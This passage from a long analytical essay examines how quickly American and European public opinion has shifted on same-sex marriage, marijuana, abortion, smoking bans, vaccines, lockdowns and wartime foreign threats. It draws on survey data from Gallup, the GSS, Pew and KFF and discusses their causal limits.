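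He combined four of these polls, from 1994 to 2008, with 2,789 respondents in total, and estimated how far contact predicted support for legal same-sex marriage. Allowing for generation, age, party, region, education, race and sex, having a gay friend or acquaintance raised the log odds of support by 0.74. For someone who would otherwise have a 35% chance of supporting it, the calculation is:

- odds without a gay friend: 0.35/0.65 = 0.54
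- odds with one: 0.54 × e^0.74 = 1.13
- chance of support: 1.13/(1 + 1.13) = 53%

The 18-point difference doesn't show that friendship changed anyone's mind, because these cross-sectional polls can't establish whether the friendship or the opinion came first. Gay people had good reason to come out first to people they expected to react kindly, and earlier research found that gay men did. In that case, tolerance was part of the reason some respondents knew they had a gay friend.

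Rosenfeld answers that the link survives after he controls for everything else known to predict support. This helps his case, but the controls are crude. Two women of the same age, party, region and education can differ greatly in warmth towards gay people, and a gay colleague would be more likely to come out to the warmer one.

His results for co-workers add to the doubt. People choose their friends but usually not their colleagues, so if contact itself changes minds, having a gay co-worker should raise support too. It did predict support on its own, with a coefficient of 0.53, but this fell to 0.10 and was no longer statistically significant once he controlled for friends, relatives and the other factors. Having a gay relative still predicted support (0.55). This favours his explanation, since people don't choose their relatives either, though gay people still choose which relatives to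 tell.

If the whole 18-point difference were causal, the 44-point rise in the share of people with a gay friend or acquaintance would have added about eight points to national support (0.44 × 18). Support in the GSS rose by 27 points between 1988 and 2008, so direct contact would explain less than a third of the rise, unless its effects grew over the years or spread to people who had no gay friends or acquaintances.

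Rosenfeld proposes that contact with gay people changes opinion slowly. The share of Americans with a gay friend or acquaintance passed 50% in about 1995, and support for same-sex marriage passed 50% in about 2012. The two shares rose at similar rates, about 17 years apart. But any two series that rise at similar rates will match if one is shifted by enough years, and he measured the lag after seeing both. Contact also poorly explains the recent fall in support among Republicans, since people seldom stop knowing that a friend is gay.

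A panel survey could show whether people's views changed after a friend came out to them, but not why the friend chose to tell them.

### What the opponents' money bought

Opponents of gay rights had far more money than supporters throughout these years. Focus on the Family, a conservative Christian organisation, took in an average of more than $150 million a year from 1990 to 2010, in 2015 dollars. The five largest national gay-rights groups together did not reach $50 million a year until 2008. Rosenfeld estimates that the opposing groups had more than ten times as much funding in the early 1990s and about three times as much in 2010.

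He concludes that the movement's resources can't explain its success. The figures support this and show that a side can outspend its opponents for two decades and still lose public opinion. Money may have had some effect, since support might have risen faster without the opposition's spending, and it did rise faster as the funding gap narrowed. Revenue is also a rough measure of spending on persuasion, because Focus on the Family worked on other causes too. But the totals leave out churches and the Republican Party, so the real imbalance was probably larger.

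After Massachusetts's highest court legalised same-sex marriage in 2003, the governor, the Catholic Church and national conservative groups backed a constitutional amendment to overturn the ruling. Supporters of same-sex marriage had less money, but they introduced legislators to married same-sex couples from their own districts, and the amendment failed. Rosenfeld credits these meetings, although national opinion was also shifting towards same-sex marriage at the time.

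### Interracial marriage, marijuana and abortion

American opinion has also reversed on moral issues other than same-sex marriage. In the table below, a negative rate means support fell.

| Issue and survey | Period | Start (%) | End (%) | Points a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve of interracial marriage (Gallup) | 1958–2021 | 4 | 94 | 1.4 |
| Marijuana should be legal (Gallup) | 1969–2023 | 12 | 70 | 1.1 |
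| Same-sex marriage should be valid (Gallup) | 1996–2022 | 27 | 71 | 1.7 |
| Legal abortion for a woman too poor to have more children (GSS) | 1972–2016 | 48.9 | 43.9 | −0.1 |

Approval of marriage between black and white people rose at a fairly even pace. Gallup measured it at 4% in 1958, 20% in 1968, 48% in 1991 and 94% in 2021, a rise of 1.2 to 1.6 points a year in each interval. In log odds, the rise averaged 0.094 a year, faster than the 0.072 for same-sex marriage between 1996 and 2022, though log odds exaggerate changes near 0% and 100%. The GSS questions on a relative marrying someone of another race are harder to compare, because the most common answer is neither for nor against. Rosenfeld notes that several of these questions show a larger total change than same-sex marriage if researchers drop the neutral answers.

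#### Marijuana and the reversal of the 1980s

Support for legal marijuana shows the risk of extrapolating from a trend in public opinion. Pew Research Center's *10 facts about Americans and marijuana* (2026) gives Gallup's readings since 1969. Support rose from 12% that year to 28% in 1977, or 2.0 points a year. At that rate, it would have reached 50% in 1988. But it fell to 25% by 1979 and 23% by 1985, and was only 25% in 1995. It first reached 50% in 2011, 23 years later than the early trend implied.

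The fall began before Ronald Reagan took office in 1981, so his administration's campaign against drugs can't have started it. The GSS recorded the same rise and fall, so the reversal wasn't caused by Gallup's sampling.

Support for legalizing marijuana rose from 31% in 2000 to 70% in 2023, or 1.7 points a year, about as fast as support for same-sex marriage. Gallup's latest reading, from October 2025, is 64%. As with same-sex marriage, this is a six-point fall from the peak, and Republicans account for most of it. Marijuana Moment's *Majority Of Americans Still Back Marijuana Legalization* (2025) quotes Gallup's finding that Republican support fell by 13 points in a single year, to 40%.

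The evidence of a decline is weaker for marijuana, which makes it harder to attribute both declines to a single conservative turn. Pew Research Center asks a different question, which offers medical use alone as a middle option, and the answers have held fairly steady since 2019. In January 2026, 55% supported legalising both medical and recreational use. Trump's administration has also loosened the federal rules on medical marijuana, so Republicans who turned against legalisation weren't simply following him.

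#### Why abortion stayed level

The first and last GSS results on abortion, 44 years apart, differ by only five points. Answers to nine of the ten abortion questions that Rosenfeld examined changed only modestly. The exception was a question about what people would do themselves. The share who said that they or their partner would have an abortion if the fetus had a serious genetic defect fell sharply between 1990 and 2004.

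Rosenfeld cites research showing that Americans' views on abortion spread further apart over the period, so some groups moved towards each extreme even though the average stayed level. The two sides' arguments may have offset each other. His account of gay rights suggests that the average also stayed level because abortion had no counterpart to millions of people coming out to their families and friends.

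### What court rulings do

In January 1973 the Supreme Court ruled in *Roe v. Wade* that the Constitution protected a right to abortion, a decision it overturned in 2022. The GSS had asked six questions about legal abortion in 1972 and repeated them in 1973, soon after the ruling. Smith reports that approval rose by 6.0 to 8.4 points on all six. The margin of error for a change between two face-to-face samples of 1,500 people, with a design effect of 2, is about 5 points, so chance is unlikely to explain the increases.

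The rise appeared only among the 85% of respondents who had heard about the decision. If the others didn't change, approval among those who had heard must have risen by about 7 to 10 points. People who follow the news tend to be better educated, and educated people were already more likely to approve of abortion. Smith controlled for education, church attendance, age and sex, and knowing about the decision still predicted approval. But nobody could tell which of the people interviewed in 1972 would later hear about it, so the comparison has the same weakness as the one between people with and without gay friends.

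The gain did not last. The question about a woman too poor to have more children was one of the six, so approval on it must have reached at least 54.9% in 1973. By 2016 approval was 43.9%, lower than before *Roe*. A ruling can apparently move opinion quickly without starting a trend.

Opinion can also move against a ruling. In June 2003 the Supreme Court struck down state laws against gay sex in *Lawrence v. Texas*. Gallup found that support for legal gay relations fell from 60% that May to 48% in late July. The ruling had set off an argument about whether same-sex marriage would come next, which may have alarmed people who did not object to the decision itself. This fall was temporary too, and by May 2011 Gallup found 64% support.

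The Supreme Court's two major rulings on same-sex marriage had little visible effect on public support for it. In June 2013 the Court struck down part of the Defense of Marriage Act, which barred federal recognition of same-sex marriages, and support went from 53% in May to 54% in July. In June 2015 it legalised same-sex marriage nationwide, and support went from 60% in May to 58% in July and 61% a year later. Polls of this size would miss an effect of two or three points, but an effect as large as the one after *Roe* should have been visible. By 2015 Americans had been arguing about same-sex marriage for more than a decade, so the ruling gave them little new to think about.

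Courts can also rule ahead of public opinion. The Supreme Court struck down bans on interracial marriage in 1967, about thirty years before a majority of Americans approved of such marriages. The 2015 decision on same-sex marriage passed by a single vote. Rosenfeld argues that it would probably have gone the other way had the Senate confirmed Robert Bork, Reagan's first choice for the seat that Anthony Kennedy later filled.

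### Britain and Ireland

Britain provides a check on the Clinton explanation, because the British Social Attitudes survey asks nearly the same question about gay sex as the GSS. The share answering "not wrong at all" fell from 17% in 1983 to 11% in 1987, then rose to 67% in 2022. The rise averaged 1.6 points a year, close to the American rate for same-sex marriage. Britain also turned from growing hostility to growing tolerance, but in the late 1980s, before Clinton ran for president and under a government that in 1988 banned local councils from "promoting" homosexuality. Clinton may have helped to set the date of the American turn, but his influence can't explain why Britain made a similar one despite hostile cues from its government.

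Ireland has held referendums on several moral issues. Referendum results have no sampling error, but they exclude people who didn't vote. Support for allowing divorce rose from 36.5% in 1986 to 50.3% in 1995, or 1.5 points a year. In 2015, 62% voted for same-sex marriage.

Irish opinion on abortion moved almost as fast. In 1983, 67% voted to put a ban in the constitution, and in 2018 only 34% voted to keep it, a fall of about one percentage point a year. This rate is approximate, because turnout rose from 54% to 64% between the two votes and the legal questions weren't exact opposites, but it is around ten times the American rate. So the long stalemate in the United States probably has more to do with American politics than with anything about abortion that makes people unwilling to change their minds.

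## Public-health measures

Support for banning smoking in American restaurants rose by more than two points a year between 1987 and 2005, faster than support for same-sex marriage. Opinion changed much faster during the COVID-19 pandemic. In 2020 the share of Americans willing to have a COVID-19 vaccine fell by 16 points in two months, then rose by 13 in the next two. Support for health measures can also decline over several years. The share of Republicans who thought schools should require the measles vaccine fell from about four in five in 2019 to barely half in 2025.

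### Smoking bans

Gallup began asking Americans in 1987 whether restaurants, hotels and workplaces should ban smoking, set aside areas for it or have no restrictions. Only 10% to 17% then favoured a total ban in these places, Gallup noted when it repeated the question in 2005.

| Venue | Total ban, 1987 (%) | Total ban, 2005 (%) | Points a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restaurants | 10 to 17 | 54 | 2.1 to 2.4 |
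| Workplaces | 10 to 17 | 41 | 1.3 to 1.7 |
| Hotels and motels | 10 to 17 | 34 | 0.9 to 1.3 |

Support for restaurant bans then grew more slowly, by about one point a year, and reached 59% in 2010, according to Partnership for Prevention's *Public Opinion is More Favorable of Cigarette Smoking in Bars* (2010). Bans in bars had less support. In Gallup's 2010 figures, 43% of Americans still wanted smoking areas in bars and 23% wanted no restrictions, which leaves about a third who favored a ban.

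Opinion changed much less evenly on a broader Gallup question, which asked whether smoking should be illegal in all public places. Support was 39% in 2001 and hardly changed for six years, according to Gallup's account in testimony to the Hawaii State Legislature (2009). It then rose to 59% by 2011, as The New Republic's *Public Opinion On "Smoke-Free" Laws Is Changing* reports. Support rose by an average of 2.0 points a year over the decade, but nearly all the increase came after 2007, at 4.8 points a year. From 2011 to 2018 support stayed between 55% and 59%.

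The two series aren't comparable because the broader question didn't offer smoking areas as a compromise. Gallup acknowledges that offering that option might have changed the results.

#### Did the laws change opinion?

Many states banned smoking in workplaces, restaurants and bars during these years. The New Republic counted 27 states with such laws in 2011, and Route Fifty's *Poll Finds One-Quarter of Americans Believe Smoking Should be Banned* (2018) gives the same number for 2018. So support stopped rising at about the time that states stopped passing new bans. This could mean that living under a ban makes people support it, or that states pass bans only when enough voters already support them, and the remaining states had too few. Gallup took the second view in 2013, describing policymakers as responding to changed attitudes.

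The decline in smoking explains only part of the rise. The share of American adults who smoke fell from roughly 40% in the 1970s to about 20% in 2015, according to Gallup, and about three in ten smokers favoured a ban on smoking in public in 2014. If total support was 57%, about 64% of non-smokers must have favoured it. Turning a fifth of the population from smokers into non-smokers would therefore add about seven points to total support, but over a much longer period than the jump after 2007 took.

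Ireland offers a better test because its smoking ban took effect nationwide on one day, 29 March 2004. The International Tobacco Control project interviewed Irish smokers shortly before the ban and again about nine months after it began. Support for a total ban rose from 13% to 46% for pubs and from 45% to 77% for restaurants. It rose less among smokers in the United Kingdom, which had no such law yet, so a general shift against smoking can't explain all of the Irish increase.

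A 33-point gain in about a year is very fast, but it happened among smokers, whose support had the most room to rise. If smokers were a quarter of Irish adults, their shift on pubs would have added about eight points to national support. The comparison also can't separate the effect of experiencing smoke-free pubs from the effect of publicity around the law, or from smokers accepting something they couldn't prevent. Still, opponents had predicted empty pubs and widespread defiance, and smokers could now see that most people obeyed.

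Older Americans are more likely than younger ones to favour a ban on smoking in public. Gallup suggests that young adults feel less need for a ban because they grew up where smoking in public was already uncommon. If that is right, seeing public places become smoke-free persuades people more than growing up with them that way.

### COVID-19 vaccines and lockdowns

In late July 2020, 66% of Americans told Gallup they would take a free, approved COVID-19 vaccine if one were available immediately. By late September only 50% said so. Most of the fall was among Democrats. President Trump was promising a vaccine before the November election, and many Democrats feared that he would rush its approval. Willingness then recovered to 58% by the end of October and 63% by late November. The recovery began before Pfizer announced its successful trial on 9 November, so the trial results can't explain all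 of it.

These swings were far faster than any lasting trend in the GSS. But people were answering a question about a product that did not exist, and what they imagined could change with each week's news.

KFF, an American health-policy research organisation, asked a more informative question. People who had not yet been vaccinated could say they would get the vaccine as soon as possible, wait and see how it worked for others, get it only if required, or definitely refuse it.

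| Answer (% of US adults) | December 2020 | March 2021 | June 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Already had a dose, or wants one as soon as possible | 34 | 61 | 68 |
| Wait and see | 39 | 17 | 10 |
| Only if required | 9 | 7 | 6 |
| Definitely not | 15 | 13 | 14 |

The share in the top row rose by 34 points in six months, while the share of firm refusers fell by one point. By November 2021, 73% of adults said they had received at least one dose, and about one in seven still refused.

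KFF also went back to people it had interviewed in January 2021 to see what they had done by June. Of those who had wanted the vaccine as soon as possible, 92% had now had a dose. So had 54% of those who had planned to wait, and 24% of those who had said "only if required" or "definitely not". In January these last two groups made up 31% and 20% of adults, which gives:

- people who had been waiting: 0.31 × 54 = 17% of adults
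- people who had resisted or refused: 0.20 × 24 = 5% of adults

So more than three-quarters of the newly vaccinated who had not been eager in January had been waiting. Most of them had wanted to see the vaccine work safely for others first, and within months it had done so for millions of people, so they could get vaccinated without reversing an opinion. Only the smaller group clearly did something they had said they would resist, and some of them may have done so because an employer insisted.

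The follow-up also shows a gap between intention and uptake. Most of the eager people got vaccinated as they had said they would, but nearly half of those who were waiting still had no dose in June. As a forecast of uptake, Gallup's 50% from September 2020 would have been more than 20 points too low.

Lockdowns raised a different problem, because nobody had polled Britons before the pandemic on closing most shops and keeping healthy people at home. Support would presumably have been tiny, but YouGov found that 93% supported the lockdown announced in March 2020. Later lockdowns can be compared only loosely, because the rules differed. A little over 70% of people in England backed the November 2020 lockdown, and about 85% backed the January 2021 lockdown, when a more infectious variant was filling hospitals.

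Opinion on lockdowns seems to have followed the state of the epidemic, with people supporting harsh rules when they thought the danger justified them. The government and the main opposition party both backed the first lockdown, and some of the 93% public support for it may have come from a rally effect, the sudden rise in support for leaders that often follows the start of a crisis.

### Compulsory childhood vaccines

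American states have long required children to get certain vaccines before starting school. Pew Research Center has asked Americans four times whether schools should require healthy children to have the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine, or whether parents should be able to decide against it even if that puts others at risk. *How Do Americans View Childhood Vaccines, Vaccine Research and Policy?* (Yam, Kikuchi and Pula, 2025) reports the results, counting people who lean towards a party as members of it.

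| Support the school requirement (%) | June 2016 | Oct 2019 | March 2023 | Oct 2025 | Points a year, 2019–2023 | Points a year, 2023–2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All adults | 82 | 82 | 70 | 69 | −3.5 | −0.4 |
| Republicans | 79 | 79 | 57 | 52 | −6.4 | −1.9 |
| Democrats | 83 | 86 | 85 | 86 | −0.3 | +0.4 |

Republicans' support for the requirement fell faster between 2019 and 2023 than their support for same-sex marriage did after 2022. Pew didn't ask the question between its 2019 and 2023 surveys, so the fall may have taken only a year or two.

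Gallup asks whether the government should require all parents to vaccinate their children against contagious diseases such as measles, or stay out of the matter. Support for a requirement fell from 81% in 1991 to 62% in 2019. WWNR's *More Americans call childhood vaccines extremely important, Gallup finds* reports the latest figures, 51% in 2024 and 56% in October 2026. Support therefore fell by about 2.4 points a year after 2019, then rose by about 2.2 points a year. But if the samples were like those in Gallup's same-sex marriage polls, the margin of error for a change between two polls is 5.7 points, so the five-point rise may be noise.

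Gallup's companion question on importance gives slightly better evidence of a recovery. The share calling childhood vaccination "extremely important" rose from 40% to 47% over the same two years. *Perceived Importance of Childhood Vaccines Edges Up* (Brenan, 2026), which presents the October poll, still describes attitudes as less favourable than in earlier decades, particularly among Republicans. The share of Republicans answering "extremely important" fell from 62% in 2001 to 27% in 2026, while the share of Democrats stayed at about two-thirds.

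In December 2022, KFF found that 28% of adults favoured letting parents refuse the MMR vaccine. Among Republicans the share was more than four in ten, up from 20% in 2019 (Genetic Literacy Project, 2023). These figures can't be read as a separate trend, because the 2019 baseline for parents in the same comparison came from Pew, according to Prensa Latina. KFF (2025) later found that 81% of parents favoured school requirements, whereas 35% had wanted parents to choose in 2022. This doesn't show a rebound in support, because the newer question mentioned that the requirements allow some exceptions, which makes them easier to accept.

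Wording also explains why polls from the same year differ so much. Gallup's figure was 56%, but Newsmax's *Reuters/Ipsos Poll* (2026) reports that 74% of Americans thought the government should require vaccines for school, including two-thirds of Republicans and nine in ten Democrats. The Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health (2026) found 77%. The 21-point gap between Gallup and Harvard is larger than the total national decline in Pew's series.

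*Most Americans Favor MMR Vaccine Requirement for Public School* (2025), from the Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania, reports that support on a question close to Pew's rose from 63% in August 2023 to 70% in April 2025. The national decline therefore seems to have ended by about 2023. But the share who strongly support school mandates fell from 47% in 2019 to 24% in a later Annenberg survey, according to CIDRAP, a health news service at the University of Minnesota. Many people evidently moved from strong to mild support, which a yes-or-no question would miss.

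### Why Republicans turned against requirements

The pandemic is the most obvious explanation, since support held steady from 2016 to 2019 and then fell. The fall doesn't seem to reflect a new fear of vaccines, because the Harvard school found that the share of Americans who considered childhood vaccines "very safe" rose from 54% in 2019 to 70% in 2022, before dropping to 63% in 2025 and 57% in 2026. Republicans' confidence did weaken, but by less than their support for requirements. In Pew's 2025 survey, 78% of them thought the MMR vaccine's benefits outweighed its risks, down from 91% in 2016, and only 52% wanted schools to require it.

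Much of the change therefore concerns compulsion. Eileen Yam told The 19th (2025) that Republican resistance appears when people are required to do something. CIDRAP's *4 in 5 Americans support childhood vaccine requirements, poll finds* reports that in a 2025 Harvard poll, 79% of those who opposed school vaccine requirements named parental choice as a major reason, while 40% named safety. People don't always report their reasons reliably, but these answers fit the trends.

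Democrats lived through the same pandemic without changing their minds about school requirements, so the pandemic alone does not explain why Republicans changed theirs. Republicans were less likely to have had a COVID-19 vaccine, so mandates were more likely to threaten their jobs, and many Republican politicians campaigned against those mandates. Ashley Kirzinger, a survey director at KFF, told the Atlanta newspaper AJC (2025) that party identity drives feelings about vaccines rather than the reverse, and that the divisions over COVID-19 are now affecting other vaccines.

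Some people must have changed their minds about vaccines, because the national total fell by 13 points, and people switching parties wouldn't change that total. If just under half of adults are Republicans or lean that way, a 27-point fall among them is enough to produce nearly all of the national drop. Some vaccine sceptics may also have become Republicans, perhaps drawn by Robert F. Kennedy Jr., a longtime campaigner against vaccines whom Trump made health secretary in 2025, but this can't be the main explanation. These polls can't show whether politicians led the change in opinion or followed it.

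#### Trust in health agencies

Trust in the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) has also fallen. CIDRAP's *Trust in CDC near pandemic-era low after vaccine schedule changes* quotes KFF's president saying that 85% of Americans and 90% of Republicans trusted the agency six years earlier, while less than half now trust it on vaccines. Hamel and Kearney (2026) present KFF's trend in *Vaccine Attitudes and Trust* and warn that the question wording changed over time, so the size of the fall is uncertain.

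The steepest recent drop in trust in the CDC coincided with little change in support for school vaccine requirements. The de Beaumont Foundation, a health charity that polls with Harvard, reports that trust in the CDC's recommendations fell from 77% in spring 2025 to 50% in 2026. Over the same period, support for school vaccine requirements in the Harvard polls fell from 79% to 77%. If that support depended heavily on trust in the CDC, it would probably have fallen further.

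This is probably because different people lost trust at different times. In January 2026, 55% of Democrats, 46% of independents and 43% of Republicans trusted the CDC on vaccines (KFF, 2026). The 12-point gap between Democrats and Republicans is about a third of the gap over school requirements in Pew's survey. KFF attributes the latest weakness in trust partly to a decline among Democrats. A Democrat who distrusts the CDC because Kennedy oversees it has no reason to oppose the measles vaccine, but a Republican who lost trust during the pandemic may have come to doubt the agency's older advice too.

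#### Changes in federal policy

Most of the decline had happened by March 2023, too early for federal policy under Kennedy to have started it. In January 2026 the government narrowed its recommendations for several childhood vaccines, including those against flu and hepatitis B (KFF, *MAGA and MAHA Parents Are More Likely Than Others*, 2026). Two months later Axios (2026) found that trust in the current childhood schedule had dropped from 71% to 60% since the previous June. Because the schedule changed between the two polls, some of those who stopped trusting it may have been vaccine supporters who preferred the old one, so the drop doesn't show a turn against vaccines.

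The policy changes may even have helped raise support in Gallup's October 2026 poll, since the thermostatic model predicts that people who see the government retreat from vaccination will want more of it. The return of measles is a rival explanation. Drudge Retort's *Back-to-back Measles Deaths Is Our New Reality* (2026) cites at least 5,838 confirmed American cases in 2026 and quotes Jyoti Pathak, a university dean, who argues that parents focus on side effects until outbreaks remind them of the disease. But YouGov's *30% of Republicans say American children get too many vaccines* (2026) reports that few Americans worried about measles affecting their own family. The gain is too small for the polls to show which explanation is right, or whether support really rose.

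### Features that went with speed

Opinion changed fastest when people faced an obvious personal risk. English support for lockdown rose as hospitals filled, and fewer Americans wanted to wait before getting vaccinated during a winter of record COVID-19 deaths. Measles in 2026 was a distant danger for most families, and opinion moved by a few percentage points at most. Personal risk doesn't affect everyone's opinion the same way, though, since about one American in seven refused a COVID-19 vaccine throughout 2021.

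Novelty also mattered. Few people had a settled view on a vaccine that scientists had just invented, and many said they were waiting for evidence. This effect is hard to separate from fear, because COVID-19 was both new and dangerous. By contrast, Americans had long known what smoking in restaurants was like, and support for banning it took decades to build.

Agreement among leaders coincided with high support for Britain's first lockdown, but opinion also changed quickly without such agreement. Republican support for vaccine requirements fell by more than six points a year while the parties disagreed. That disagreement limited the change in national support, because support among Democrats, who made up about half the population, stayed the same.

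A law already in force can speed up acceptance, as Ireland's smoking ban did among smokers, but only if people notice the law and find it tolerable. Support for school vaccine requirements fell even though they had been in force for decades. Most parents had complied without thinking much about it, and then COVID-19 mandates revived the argument over compulsory vaccination.

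## Wartime enemies and foreign threats

Opinion about wars and foreign countries has moved faster than opinion on any of the moral issues. The share of Americans willing to risk war to help Britain nearly doubled between May 1940 and April 1941. The share of Russians with a good opinion of the United States doubled in two months in 2018, then fell by two-fifths of that gain over the next two months. Some of these shifts disappeared within two years, and those that lasted usually did so because the danger that caused them continued.

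### Helping Britain, 1940–41

After Germany attacked France in May 1940, Gallup repeatedly asked Americans whether it was more important to keep out of the war or to help England win, "even at the risk of getting into the war". *Stay Out of Europe's 'Shooting War' but Help Great Britain, Voters Say* (Gallup, 1941) gives nine readings, excluding people with no opinion.

| | May 1940 | June | July | Aug | Sept | Oct | Dec | Jan 1941 | April |
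|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help England, even at the risk of war (%) | 36 | 36 | 39 | 47 | 52 | 50 | 60 | 68 | 67 |

Support rose by 31 points in 11 months, and 29 of those points came between July and January. The whole rise is 1.28 in log odds, a change that would have taken support for same-sex marriage about 18 years at its average pace. Gallup's interviewers at the time chose whom to question within quotas, so the usual margins of error apply only loosely, but the rise is too large to be noise.

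Most Americans still did not want to enter the war. Time's *War & Peace* reports that 19% of voters favoured entering it in June 1940, 15% in July and 17% that autumn. Gallup's figure was 12% in January 1941 and 17% in March. That April, according to Teaching American History, 41% would have let the navy guard ships carrying supplies to Britain, but only 17% would have sent part of the army. Americans had come to accept much more risk to help Britain, but their view on joining the war had barely changed. Anyone measuring the effect of a campaign for intervention would have concluded that it worked if they asked about helping Britain, and that it failed if they asked about joining the war.

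Americans also changed their minds about the First World War. In November 1939, 59% thought that entering it had been a mistake, but by December 1940 only 39% did. People were judging the old war in light of the new one. About a third of those who stopped calling entry a mistake became undecided rather than concluding that it had been right.

The timing makes it hard to attribute the change to a single event. France asked for an armistice in mid-June, yet support for helping Britain was flat from May to June and rose only three points by July. The big gains began in August, when Britain was holding off the German air force. Perhaps people needed a few weeks to absorb the defeat of France, or wanted to see that Britain would survive long enough to use the help. President Roosevelt and his allies also spent those weeks arguing for aid.

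The last jump, from 60% to 68%, may have been faster than the newspaper's table suggests. Gallup's published volume dates the 60% figure to interviews in the first week of January. If the 68% came from later that month, the jump coincided with the start of the debate on Lend-Lease, Roosevelt's plan to supply Britain without demanding cash.

### The Soviet Union as ally and adversary

After Germany invaded the Soviet Union in June 1941, Americans quickly took sides. Newsweek's *The War and Public Opinion* (1941) reports a Gallup poll in which 72% wanted a Russian victory and 4% a German one. This preference between two dictatorships didn't mean that Americans liked or trusted the Soviet government.

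Americans' trust in Russia grew during the wartime alliance but fell soon after the war. The National Opinion Research Center's *The Climate of Opinion In the United States and Other Countries* (1947) describes their confidence in Russian cooperation as fluctuating widely. Confidence was highest after the Yalta conference of February 1945 and again at the end of the war, and lowest in the spring and autumn of 1946. Gallup found about 54% willing to trust Russia to cooperate in August 1945 and about 35% early the next year, a fall of roughly 19 points in six months. Old Magazine Articles quotes a later claim that within a year of Japan's surrender "almost nobody" expected cooperation, but this overstates the fall.

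By then the dispute was over Soviet troops who had stayed in Iran past the agreed date. *Public Favors Firm Tone With Russia, No Appeasement, National Poll Finds* (Gallup, 1946) reports that in interviews from 15 to 24 March, 7% approved of Russia's policy in world affairs and 71% disapproved. Half wanted a firm response of some kind. In autumn 1947, Gallup found that three-quarters of Americans thought Russia was seeking world domination.

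The new hostility lasted for years. In the mid-1950s, when Gallup asked Americans to place Russia on a scale from "like very much" to "dislike very much", between 86% and 91% chose the unfavourable end. By 1972 the share had fallen to 43%. The two countries had by then gone almost two decades without a direct war, and that year they reached their first agreements to limit long-range nuclear weapons.

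The second chill shows how quickly a reaction to a foreign threat can come and go. Smith's *American Attitudes Toward the Soviet Union and Communism* (1983) tracks answers to a question about whether the country was spending too much, too little or about the right amount on "the military, armaments and defense". The share answering "too little" rose from 29.2% in 1978 to 60.2% in 1980, after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan and the seizure of American hostages in Iran. By 1982 it had fallen to 30.9%, leaving about 5% of the gain.

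Dislike of Russia lasted longer than support for defence spending. It rose from 49% in February 1979 to 73% in January 1980 and was still 61% in 1982, though the question wording varied slightly. So support for spending didn't collapse because Americans had forgiven the Soviet Union. Smith's explanation, which is close to the thermostatic model, is that the government had publicly raised defence spending and people no longer thought the armed forces were badly short of money. He later noted that the crises had faded and that media coverage had turned against further increases, either of which could also have reduced support.

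Hostility did not spread to everything connected with the enemy, either. Smith found no growth in support for restricting the civil liberties of American Communists in the 1970s or early 1980s, as the Cold War returned, even though people who disliked Russia were more likely to favour such restrictions.

### The rally effect

In 1970 the political scientist John Mueller used presidential approval ratings to describe the rally effect, the jump in support for a country's leaders or forces during an international crisis. He looked for sudden, dramatic international events that directly involved the president.

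Gallup recorded its largest rally in presidential approval after the attacks of 11 September 2001. George W. Bush's approval was 51% on 7–10 September, 86% on 14–15 September and 90% a week later. By mid-March 2003 it had fallen to 58%, so only 7 of the 39 points gained remained after 18 months. It then jumped to 71% within days of the invasion of Iraq. These figures measure how people judge a president's performance, which changes more easily than their views on policy. But the attacks also made Americans willing to accept wars and security measures that few had discussed that summer.

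Confidence in the military rose by 27.1 points, a GSS record, between the surveys of February and March 1990 and those of the same months in 1991, which took place during and just after the Gulf War victory over Iraq. Smith reports that liking for Israel also rose by 23 points and confidence in organised religion by 14. He considers only the rise in religious confidence hard to explain. By the next GSS, in 1993, confidence in the military had lost more than half of its gain.

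The usual explanation for rallies is patriotism. An attack makes people think of themselves as members of a nation, and the president represents it. Richard Brody and Robert Shapiro proposed a different explanation in the late 1980s. At the start of a crisis, the administration controls most of the information, and opposition politicians say little because they know little and fear looking disloyal, so news reports contain much less criticism than usual. People who normally hear that the president is failing now hear their own party's leaders supporting him, and they adjust their opinion.

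The two accounts differ on when a rally should end. If patriotism drives it, approval should fall as the sense of danger fades. If the opposition's silence drives it, approval should fall when the opposition starts criticising, even if the danger is just as great. But opposition leaders keep quiet while the public is angry and start criticising again once it's safe, so their silence may be a result of the patriotic mood.

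John Kennedy's approval rose to 83% after the failed invasion of Cuba at the Bay of Pigs in 1961, so the public doesn't rally only after successes. Both accounts can explain the rise, since Americans may have felt threatened by Cuba and Republican leaders mostly refrained from criticizing Kennedy. A crisis in which the opposition criticized the president from the first day would better distinguish between the two accounts, but such crises are rare and tend to be less serious.

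### Shifts that lasted

Opinion about the Vietnam War changed more slowly than in these rallies and didn't reverse. Rosenfeld reports answers to an ANES question on whether the country did the right thing in getting into the fighting or should have stayed out. The share answering "stayed out" rose from 22.5% in 1964 to 56.9% in 1972, or 4.3 points a year. He also cites Page and Shapiro's finding that the share calling the war a mistake rose by about 30 points between 1967 and 1971, or 7.5 points a year.

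He left the question out of his typical rates because the war was changing. In 1964 few Americans had died and officials expected to win. By 1972 neither was true, so someone could have applied the same standard in both years and given different answers. The same holds for most opinions about wars. These changes in opinion are real, but part of what looks like persuasion is people responding to new facts.

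Finland is the clearest recent case of a fast shift that lasted. In January 2022, a poll for the newspaper *Helsingin Sanomat* found 28% of Finns in favour of joining NATO, 42% against and 30% unsure. A poll for the broadcaster Yle, under way when Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February, found 53% in favour, 28% against and 19% unsure. Support rose by 25 points in about six weeks, while opposition fell by 14 and the undecided share by 11, though these changes are approximate because different firms ran the two polls. Yle's later polls put support at 62% in March and 76% in May.

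Swedish opinion moved the same way, but less sharply. The polling firm Demoskop found 42% in favour of NATO membership in January, 51% in early March and 57% in April. Both countries joined, and large majorities have continued to support membership. The attack on Ukraine continued, so the original reason for joining remained, whereas the reason for the shift in American opinion disappeared when the Gulf War ended.

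American views of China worsened over several years. Pew Research Center found 47% with an unfavourable view in 2018, 60% in 2019 and 73% in the summer of 2020, a rise of about 12 points a year. Half of that rise came before the pandemic, during a trade war that leaders in both parties defended in some form. The figure reached 83% in 2023 and was still 77% in 2025. Pew moved these questions from telephone to its online panel after 2020, so the rise after 2020 is less certain.

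Allies can fall out of favour just as fast. YouGov found that the share of Danes with a favourable view of the United States fell from 48% in August 2024 to 20% in early 2025, after President Trump renewed his demand for Greenland. In Pew's surveys, the share of Canadians with a favourable view fell from 54% in 2024 to 34% in 2025, after he imposed tariffs and spoke of annexing Canada. The United States had not attacked either country, and the threat consisted largely of Trump's statements, which both publics had good reason to take seriously.

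### Do events or leaders move opinion?

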